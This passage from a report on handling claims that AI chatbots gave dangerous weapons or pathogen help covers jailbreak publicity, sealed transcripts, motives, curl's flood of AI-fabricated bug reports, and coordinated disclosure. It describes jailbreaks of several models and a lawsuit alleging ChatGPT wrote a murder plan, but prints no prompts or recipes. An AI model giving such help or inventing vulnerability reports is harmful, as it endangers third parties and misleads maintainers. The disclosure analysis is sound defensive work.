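The 30% increase applies only to deaths by the reported method. If that method accounts for a fifth of all suicides, total suicides rise by 6%. The small change in the last row is for a single extra article. If the effect compounded with each article, 20 articles at the top of the range would mean a 17% increase.

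Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not test whether the coverage caused the deaths, and found signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished. They also left out studies of new methods that had previously been rare. This matters here because a weapon suggested by a chatbot is likely to be unfamiliar. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, a literature review, points to growing evidence that heavy coverage helps publicise unusual and novel methods.

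The percentages for suicide do not apply to weapons. In one US survey, 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, so even a small influence can reach many vulnerable people. Very few people are considering a biological attack, and those who are need materials and skill as well as an idea. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 hypothesis paper, treats suicide as the best-established imitation effect, which implies that the evidence for imitation of other violence is weaker.

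The content of a report probably matters here, as it does in coverage of suicide. Reports that describe a method tend to precede increases in suicide, while reports about people coping with a crisis tend to precede decreases. A newspaper can likewise report that a safeguard failed without describing the weapon.

### The case for publicity

People who publicise these claims argue that users deserve a warning, that developers fix what is public, and that silence protects the negligent.

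The first argument depends on who is in danger. A story about the man who replaced table salt with bromide can keep readers from making the same mistake, but only if it names bromide. Readers who learn that a chatbot described a pathogen can do almost nothing with that information to protect themselves.

The second argument has some support from software, where companies treat flaws as more urgent when they are public or about to be. The same may be true of chatbots. Meta told CNN it had put a fix in place after CNN's test. By contrast, NBC News sent OpenAI its findings privately, and the jailbreak still appeared to work on several models when NBC published its story.

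David Relman's case supports the third argument, because customers and officials can't press a company that he isn't allowed to name.

According to the New York Times article in The Star, Kevin Esvelt and other scientists worry that news stories could give attackers a road map, but hope that public scrutiny will push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt said of the companies, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." He shared some transcripts of his chats and held back others that he thought were too dangerous.

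That remark supports warning the companies, which an expert can do in private. Esvelt has also tried warning officials privately. In 2023 he used ChatGPT's instructions to choose the components of a deadly pathogen, and a colleague took them, unassembled, to a White House meeting. Nearly three years later, the Times used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the same virus. This weakens the argument that a private warning is enough, though it doesn't prove that a newspaper story in 2023 would have worked better.

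Esvelt also said Anthropic had changed its filters so that Claude would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the Times checked, the current version refused but suggested an older one, which discussed the threat in detail. Anthropic said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Without the newspaper's check, readers would have heard only about the filter change.

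Publicity can reduce misuse if it speeds up the fix enough. Suppose a secret jailbreak attracts one malicious attempt a day, and the developer would take 60 days to fix it without publicity but only 10 with it.

| Course of action | Attempts per day | Days until the fix | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Publish the story without the prompt | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Publish the story with the prompt | 20 | 10 | 200 |

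In this example, publicity brings the fix six times sooner, so it reduces the total number of attempts if daily attempts rise less than sixfold. In the Symantec data, the increase ranged from 2-fold to 100,000-fold, so publicity could easily do more harm than good if the story included the prompt. Fixes to a downloadable model don't reach the copies people already have, so publicity can only increase attempts on those copies, though it may make the next release safer.

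### What NBC News and The New York Times withheld

NBC News withheld its prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several models. It published the subjects it asked about, the models' names, most of the success rates and a general outline of the test. These details were enough for readers to judge the claim, but they also showed anyone looking for a compliant model which ones to try. The two most compliant models could be downloaded, so naming them carried a lasting risk. But naming them also alerted businesses building products on those models, so on balance NBC was probably right to do it.

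The Times withheld the name of Relman's pathogen and other specifics at his request. General readers lose little, since few could use the name to judge whether the answer was correct. But the omission prevents other microbiologists from checking his account. The newspaper could have reduced that problem by having a second specialist review the details in confidence and quoting their assessment.

Both newsrooms told readers that they had left something out, which is honest but has a drawback. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because secrecy makes the hidden material seem valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. It is therefore better to write "We have omitted technical details" than "this was too dangerous to print."

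### What to publish, delay, paraphrase or omit

An editor can consider whether each detail would help readers judge one of the five assertions or protect themselves, and whether it would help someone who wanted to do harm. The editor should publish details that help only readers and omit those that help only an attacker. If a detail would help both, the editor should paraphrase it, or delay publishing it until the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed.

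| Detail | Default | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim, their evidence and the developer's reply | Publish | Withhold a name if the person would be at risk |
| Model and version | Delay, then publish | Publish sooner if users are in danger or the developer refuses to act |
| Number of attempts and successes | Publish with the model's name | A success rate means little without both |
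| General type of jailbreak | Paraphrase | A few words are enough |
| Exact wording of a jailbreak | Omit, even after a fix | It may work on other models |
| An expert's verdict on the answer | Publish | Specify what the expert read |
| Agents, quantities, steps and targets | Omit | Name a substance if the story warns people not to use it |
| An original idea for an attack | Omit | Paraphrase only if a specialist confirms that it is already widely known |

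A specialist should read the whole draft before publication, because details that are harmless separately can together reveal one that was left out. People who share a claim on social media should take similar care. Someone who sees the nerve-agent post with a recipe attached should report it to the developer and not repost the image, even to criticise it.

### Proving that a sealed transcript existed

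If a claimant withholds a transcript, sceptics may suspect that it doesn't exist, or that the claimant will write it later to fit the facts. The claimant can address both suspicions without revealing the text by publishing a hash of the transcript.

A hash function converts a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can practically recover an unknown long text from its hash, or write a second text with the same hash. Security websites often print hashes beside downloads. Packet Storm's page for *Before We Knew It* includes a 64-character string that begins 875340ef.

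A claimant can use one as follows:

1. Save the complete transcript in a file, with the date, model and settings.
2. Add a long string of random characters to the file.
3. Calculate the file's hash and publish it somewhere with a reliable date that the claimant can't alter, such as a newspaper.
4. Keep the file sealed and make no changes to it, since even an extra space would change the hash.
5. Later, give the file to an evaluator, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

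The random characters prevent readers from guessing redacted text. If the claimant published the transcript with only the pathogen's name blacked out, a reader could, without those characters, try one pathogen after another until the transcript's hash matched the published one.

If the hashes match, the file existed when the claimant published the hash and hasn't changed since. The match doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the text, because a forger can also hash an invented transcript. A dishonest claimant could also publish hashes of several versions and later reveal only the most convenient version, so an evaluator should ask how many hashes the claimant has published. The method works best alongside the developer's log or a notarised session, which can show where the text came from.

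### How retelling changes a claim

Even a careful news story can lose its qualifications when others repeat it. After Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek put both the claim and Anthropic's denial under its headline. Later that June, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a two-sentence post headed "Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days", which did not mention that Anthropic disputed both Pliny's claim and Amazon's. One of his readers asked what the jailbreak meant in practice if most users could not repeat it, which the post had not addressed.

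Retellings of a 2022 experiment often leave out the word "potential". Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxic chemicals instead of avoiding them, and within hours it had generated thousands of potential new compounds. Bergen stresses the word "potential" and quotes another scholar, Audrey Kurth Cronin, who pointed out that nobody had shown that the chemicals could be made or would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same method, and very few of their candidates reach production. A retelling that says AI "invented thousands of chemical weapons" presents unproven candidates as working weapons.

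Retelling can also make a well-supported claim look baseless. An undated page on AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, states that no credible reporting supports the claim that scientists gave The New York Times chat transcripts about deadly pathogens. The page lists its source as "NYTimes", and the Times had published that report, naming scientists and quoting the chats. The page refers to "the available context provided here", which suggests that a language model may have written it from a short extract.

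Journalists can make a story's qualifications harder to drop when others repeat it by putting them in the headline. "Tester says he got past Fable 5's safeguards; Anthropic disputes it" is longer than Schneier's headline, but someone who copies only that line will still include both the claim and the fact that Anthropic disputes it.

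## Motives for making, inflating and denying claims

Almost everyone who makes, repeats or denies a claim of dangerous help gains something if others believe them. The gain may be money, attention, a change in policy or a better position in court, but having something to gain doesn't make the person wrong.

### Who gains from a claim

Independent testers earn reputations and bounties, such as Anthropic's $25,000 payment for a universal jailbreak. The reputation of the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator rests largely on announcements like the one about Claude Fable 5. Both rewards favour claims that sound new and severe.

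Security vendors gain customers from claims that AI models give dangerous help. Cisco sells products for protecting AI systems, and Amy Chang, its head of AI threat research, said nobody can completely protect a model from a persistent enough user, according to The Next Web. That belief is good for Cisco's business, but it also appears to be true, since Anthropic, which would benefit if people believed the opposite, has argued that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", according to Axios.

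Campaigners can use these claims to gain support for the rules they want. Kevin Esvelt, who supplied several of the transcripts in the New York Times investigation, thinks AI companies should withhold much more biological information from everyone except approved users, according to the text in The Star. Alarming transcripts help that cause. But he has consulted for two of the companies he criticised, so any financial interest he has probably gives him a reason not to criticise them.

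People who sue a developer over its chatbot may win damages, so they have a reason to quote only the chatbot's worst replies. One lawsuit, covered in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. Another, covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

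Newspapers gain readers from frightening stories, and may have other interests too. The Times discloses in its investigation that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. On July 9, 2026, the Times and 16 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked a federal court for sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", the Free Speech Center reports.

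The lawsuit gives the Times a reason to make OpenAI look bad, but it doesn't explain the article very well. The article also criticises Google and Anthropic, and evidence that ChatGPT discusses pathogens would do little to prove that OpenAI copied news stories. The Times disclosed the conflict, so readers can judge this for themselves.

Officials have decisions to defend. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Axios reported that the administration also portrayed Katie Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Moussouris is the outside expert who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5 and found it harmless. Her politics have no bearing on what Amazon's researchers typed. It is fairer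 to question her business interests, since her post ends by advertising her company's skill at coordinating responses to software flaws. Even so, the sensible response would have been to ask a second expert to read the report.

Playing down a claim that its model is dangerous protects a developer's sales, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public shortly before the Fable 5 dispute. But a company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Outsiders can sometimes test that kind of advertising. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models partly because of their skill at hacking, and offered open-source projects access to help them find their own flaws. One of these was curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes project leader Daniel Stenberg's assessment that one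 of the model's five findings was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were mistaken. Experts have examined curl's code unusually closely, though, so a model could find little there and still be dangerous to weaker software.

### Amazon as investor and competitor

Amazon, whose report led the government to restrict Fable 5, had billions of dollars at stake both as an investor in Anthropic and through its business with the company. Nolan (2026) writes in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, with more to come. A week before Amazon called officials, its stake was estimated to be worth $135 billion to $160 billion. Anthropic had also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and Amazon resells Claude to businesses.

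But Amazon also backs Anthropic's main rival. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it upfront, according to ABI Research. The same month, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building AI agents. Amazon also sells models that compete with Claude, and the export controls affected none of them, as AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out.

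A rough calculation suggests that Amazon had more to lose than to gain. If the dispute cut Anthropic's $965 billion value by 5%, a 15% shareholder would lose about $7 billion. To offset that, the first $15 billion Amazon put into OpenAI would have to grow by almost half. Amazon's report therefore looks like a statement against its own interests, which usually deserves extra trust. However, Amazon may have expected the matter to stay private, or feared blame if someone misused a model it resells. Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its advice on security risks, but Axios's sources said that Amazon had called the officials. Outsiders cannot tell from these facts why it made the call.

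### Bug reports to the curl project

The curl project has unusually good records of what happens when people are rewarded for claims and can easily produce them with AI. In 2019 it began paying for reports of security flaws, as Stenberg recalls in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). During 2025 it received a growing number of worthless reports that people had generated with language models. In his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one that named a nonexistent function, described a crash that does not happen and included made-up output from a debugging tool.

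Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The project ended the bounty that month. It wrote in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

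Money was only part of the explanation. In March curl returned to HackerOne, the website it had used to receive reports, but still paid nothing. People soon sent reports at about double the 2025 rate, even though they were no longer paid, and the reports were better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) puts the share that described a real vulnerability at 15% to 16%, at or above its level before the flood. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better models therefore probably did more to improve the reports than the end of the bounty did.

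By October, made-up reports were "practically gone", according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), though every recent report had involved AI. Many now come with a reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers the flaw, so a maintainer can run it instead of trusting the reporter. The workload is still heavy. About ten reports arrived each day for part of that month, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026, and each takes hours to days of work, according to his slides. Even at three hours each, one day's reports would take 30 hours. The project now asks people to file all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them.

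Exaggeration has outlasted fabrication. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. In November an Anthropic service that scans open-source software emailed curl to disclose 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which it rated as low severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts:

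| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The suggested fix for the last one would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, though someone who counted only vulnerabilities would call the email 89% wrong.

The maintainers also have a motive to reject reports, because every vulnerability they confirm brings them extra work. Stenberg says openly that the project has raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability and that he aims to reject more reports. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a similar conflict of interest, with far more money involved. In curl's case, though, anyone can read the 45 reports and dispute the verdicts.

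### Why true claims go unreported

The same interests keep some true claims from becoming public. Testing whether a model will give dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's usage rules, so anyone who reports a success admits to breaking them and may lose their account. Companies sometimes promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws. But according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), these promises may not cover jailbreaks, which security programmes often exclude. Someone who got a dangerous answer without a jailbreak may be even more reluctant to report it, since the request could look like evidence of a crime.

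Testers who join an official bounty programme avoid some of that risk but give up much of their freedom to speak. Participants in Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks must not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's equivalent, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a tester might not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some people choose not to join at all. One commenter on OpenAI's programme wrote that the work matched their interests but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask."

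Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published jailbreak or dangerous answer can help attackers, sometimes after a fix. OpenAI also cites user privacy as a reason to limit access to ChatGPT logs in the Times case.

These reasons justify withholding prompts, answers and names, but not permanently hiding the fact that someone found a jailbreak or how long the company took to fix it. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and lets testers publish once they have agreed on the timing, so looser terms are possible at least in that field. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the stricter terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Both have interests of their own, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and they propose an independent body that would work with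 outside specialists to grade jailbreaks. But readers can check their main evidence in the programmes' terms.

A developer may also want to keep a report out of its files. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting their models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." A plaintiff claiming negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the company's own files show that it knew of the danger. Opponents in court can obtain a company's private records. In the copyright litigation, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

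In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain the silence, but so could a shortage of staff to read the inbox. Ignoring the email would also be a risky way to avoid liability, because if Barton-Cooper kept a copy, a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company was warned and did nothing.

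### What a motive justifies

A motive matters because it affects how likely a person is to make a false claim. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true before learning who made it. If it comes from a vendor who would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, the probability rises only to 27%. A scientist with nothing to gain might make the claim 30% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false, which would raise the probability to 79%.

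The vendor's word gives the claim almost no support here, but it doesn't count against it. The probability would fall below 20% only if the vendor were more likely to make the claim if it were false than if it were true, and wanting to sell something rarely has that effect.

Suppose the vendor shares the prompt and an independent tester gets the alleged answer. If the chance of that result is 80% when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises from 27% to 86%, higher than it was for the scientist's unsupported claim. The vendor's motive no longer matters much, because the vendor didn't control the test.

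A motive is therefore a reason to demand evidence that someone else can check, but not to reject the claim. OpenAI's lawyers demanded such evidence in the copyright case when they asked the court for the prompts behind the Times's examples of ChatGPT copying its articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Stenberg applies a similar rule when people urge him to ignore reports written with AI. A real vulnerability endangers curl's users however it was found.

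Knowing the motive also helps a triager decide what to ask for.

| Claimant or critic | What they are likely to distort | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | Severity and novelty | Every attempt, including failures |
| Security vendor | How widespread the problem is | Results for each model, with the method |
| Rival or investor | How the model compares with others | The same test on competing models |
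| Campaigner | Uplift | The less alarming chats, and a comparison with a web search |
| Litigant | Context | The whole conversation |
| News outlet | How likely harm is | What each expert read and concluded |
| Official | Urgency | The report behind the decision, or an independent review of it |
| Developer | Uplift, in either direction | Logs, and comparisons on tasks an outsider chose |

Amazon had obvious interests, since it backs both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was right about the part of its claim that others could check. Anthropic acknowledged the bypass, as The Free Press Journal reported, and moved to block it despite calling it an edge case, according to The Decoder. Dismissing the report because Amazon backs OpenAI would have meant missing a real weakness. But the fact that Amazon was hurting its own investment in Anthropic was not enough reason to accept the further claim that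 the bypass threatened national security, which no published test has shown.

The AI Directory page wrongly called the Times's transcripts story unsupported, though it had no evident stake. A reader who trusted the page because it seemed neutral would have dismissed a well-documented report.

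## Lessons from software vulnerability disclosure

A claimant who wants a model fixed has to tell someone who can fix it. People who find software flaws follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw, and the public learns about it after a fix or an agreed delay.

### One flaw from report to public notice

React is a free toolkit that programmers use to build websites. On November 29, 2025, Lachlan Davidson told Meta's bug bounty programme that an attacker could run code on many servers that used React, without logging in. React (2025) gives the timeline of what followed:

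1. **Reproduction.** Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw the next day.
2. **Severity score.** The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
3. **Fix.** The React team had one by December 1.
4. **Embargo.** For two more days the team kept the flaw out of public view while it tested the fix with hosting companies and other affected projects. Some hosts set up temporary defences.
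5. **Public notice.** On December 3 the team released the fix, listed the affected versions and thanked Davidson by name. The flaw also got a number in CVE, the public register of software flaws. The team held back further technical details until more people had installed the fix.

Davidson (2025) writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that the hosts' defences helped vulnerable sites from the moment the notice appeared. But fake demonstrations of the attack soon spread, and some publications and vulnerability databases repeated them. The fakes worked only on sites whose programmers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, so a site owner who saw one fail might wrongly have felt safe. A real demonstration began circulating after about 30 hours. CIRCL's database entry, *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)*, records that ransomware gangs have used the flaw.

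Publicity also brought more reports. By December 4, two other people had reported related but less serious flaws, according to React (2025). BeyondMachines reports that the first fix for one of these flaws was incomplete and that the remaining problem got its own vulnerability number.

### When a flaw affects several companies

Davidson had one obvious place to send his report. When a flaw affects many companies, or the responsible company doesn't answer, the finder can ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988.

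*An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that CERT/CC staff first check the report and decide whether to take the case. They then contact the vendor, the company that makes the product, and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to reach it. If the vendor replies, they help it test a fix and warn other companies whose products contain the same code. If it doesn't, they try to warn those companies themselves, send the vendor a reminder, and publish.

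Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw applies whether or not a fix exists, so a vendor can't prevent publication by ignoring a report. The centre may publish earlier or later if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw. When it announced the 45-day rule, it said it would still not publish code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Government Technology.

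CERT/CC has already tried vulnerability disclosure with jailbreaks. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25.

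DeepSeek is the only vendor with a statement in CERT/CC's notice, and it called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC marked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as "Unknown" and wrote that it had received no statement from them. Yet elsewhere in the notice it wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services. Readers can't tell from this which chatbots still had the problem.

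### Disputed and rejected entries

An entry in the CVE register is reserved, published or rejected. It can also be tagged "disputed", either temporarily or indefinitely, according to the notes to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. An older copy of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allows the register to publish an entry with this tag when the evidence does not prove that a vulnerability exists. Each side must document its reasons. VulDB, one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, adds the objector's reasoning to the public entry and rejects only entries that are entirely wrong.

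A rejected entry can still describe a real flaw. Next.js, a popular system built on React, includes its own copy of React's code, which many security tools would not have recognised. The React flaw therefore got a second number for Next.js, but the register later rejected that number as a duplicate. Someone who looked up only the second number might have thought Next.js was safe.

Claims about AI models need public records like those kept for software vulnerabilities. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 could have had a public entry tagged "disputed" that listed Amazon's and Anthropic's reasons and left out technical detail. Anyone who closes a claim should record whether it was false, a duplicate, outside the rules or impossible to check, because readers may otherwise take "closed" to mean that the claim was false.

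### What does not carry over to models

Private reporting, deadlines, dated notices and credit all work for claims about models. Four other parts of the process need changes.

Reproduction is harder for AI models than for software because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a model has no clear line between exploited and non-exploited states. A jailbreak may work one time in three, whereas an attack on unpatched software usually either works or doesn't.

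For the same reason, it is harder to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose a developer cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 50% to 1%. A tester who tries it 20 times will probably see only refusals and may report that the problem is gone, but an attacker who tries it 300 times will probably get through. The developer should publish the success rate before and after the fix, with the number of attempts, instead of just calling the jailbreak "fixed".

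One technique can also work on many models, which makes it hard to set an embargo that suits every developer. If each of eight developers has an 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 45 days, independently of the others, the chance that all eight finish in time is only 17%. Publishing the technique on day 45 would therefore probably expose users of at least one unfixed model. A notice that names the slow developers but omits the technique would put pressure on them with much less risk to users.

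The last difference is that the proof may itself be dangerous. A researcher can demonstrate a software flaw by making a test server run a harmless command, but the proof that a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent is the explanation itself. Longpre and colleagues faced a similar problem with images of child sexual abuse, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. Child safety groups advised them to send the evidence only to an authorised body and a cleaned-up report to everyone else. The same approach would also suit claims about weapons.

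The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is little use for scoring jailbreaks, since it measures damage to computer systems. In December 2023, Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, gave a score of 6.5 out of 10 to a way around ChatGPT's rules on describing pictures. OpenAI replied on the same day, saying that this type of flaw was outside its bounty programme. The score counts the bypass as a serious loss of confidential data but doesn't measure how dangerous an answer is. Anthropic's draft severity scale tries to fill that gap for hacking.

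### Where people can report a jailbreak

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Many of these companies sell data tools or applications, so the 36% figure doesn't describe the big chatbot developers, which tend to have fuller policies.

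Piao and colleagues also found that three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks (27%) treated them as in scope. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of threats to their systems and customers' data than reports of harmful answers.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. People who receive reports said it was critical to know whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, but only two of the forms included a question about this.

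Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted detail. The resulting system, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows the longer questions only where they are relevant. The required fields identify the reporter and the AI system, classify and describe the flaw, and record its impact and the time. Optional fields include a session identifier for finding the log, steps to reproduce the flaw, the country, supporting files and plans for publication. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several organisations at once. Researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

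Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the main developers' channels in August 2026.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, and an open programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The bounty requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement, and the open programme is unpaid |
| OpenAI | A bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | It requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement |
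| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | They give no acknowledgement and no way to describe the method |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | Barton-Cooper's 2025 report drew only an automatic reply |

Anthropic made the biggest improvement in 2026 by opening its second programme after the government order that took Fable 5 offline. It has also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek. Google's exclusion of jailbreaks was in place by October 2025 and remained in August 2026.

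OpenAI has a public form for reporting harmful content, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to a developer. CERT/CC offers an indirect route, since it takes reports about any company's products. But neither route guarantees that the right team will read the report, and the 2025 notice suggests that even CERT/CC struggles to get an answer.

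### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google launched a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, give two reasons. First, Google's feedback buttons automatically record details, such as the model version, that its safety teams need to diagnose the problem. Second, fixing a jailbreak takes long-term training across the whole model, which fits poorly with a programme that Google says is meant to provide "timely, valuable rewards". Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policy, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible".

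Most reporting forms collect too little detail. A form could include fields for the model version and a description of the method.

The argument about slow remedies is weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the Fable 5 order. A quick filter may be imperfect, but it can protect people while training continues.

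The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session makes sense for stolen data, where the victim would be another customer, but it makes little sense for a poison recipe, which puts someone outside the conversation at risk. No developer can stop every jailbreak, but a bounty could pay only for the worst ones.

An earlier rule from Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were "already available online". The rule effectively rejected reports that showed no uplift, even if a safeguard had failed. This saves money on trivial reports, but Google would learn less about which safeguards are weak.

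### Proposals for a better system

Longpre and colleagues want standard reports that several organisations can read automatically. They also want safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 18% of the policies they studied that didn't mention AI, and in more than twice that share of the policies that did.

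Safe harbour for weapons-related testing should be narrow, because someone planning an attack could call it research, and a company can't promise that the police will also treat a tester's work as legitimate. It could cover people who stop at the first sign of a dangerous answer, report it promptly and delete their copy when asked, but not people who keep going to see how much they can get.

In their joint September 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute recommended that developers define clearly what they want reported, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also warned that sorting reports can be expensive and that a disclosure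 programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

The warning about cost now looks correct. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google suspended its bounty for flaws in open-source software in October 2026. Google said that many of the automated reports flooding in were invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). A public form for reporting jailbreaks could be suspended for the same reason, since a person can produce a frightening screenshot even faster than a fake software flaw.

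Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. It would vet the people who submit reports, grade each jailbreak, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers finance, and release statistics such as how long each model's fixes took.

A clearing house that grades jailbreaks and notifies every developer would spare a finder from sending five reports to five companies. But Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by not storing reports, though a clearing house could hardly grade jailbreaks without storing the reports. Notifying every developer also increases the number of people who know the technique. And if developers pay for the clearing house, they may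 be able to influence its grades.

Getting developers to cooperate is probably the hardest problem. CERT/CC was independent, had decades of experience and notified the companies directly, yet it had a statement from only one of them when it published. A clearing house would do better if developers agreed in advance to reply by a deadline, and if it named those that missed the deadline in its statistics. In the meantime, developers could adopt Barton-Cooper and Gleave's simpler proposals, such as accepting reports all year and publishing the criteria they use to grade them.

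### A specimen intake form

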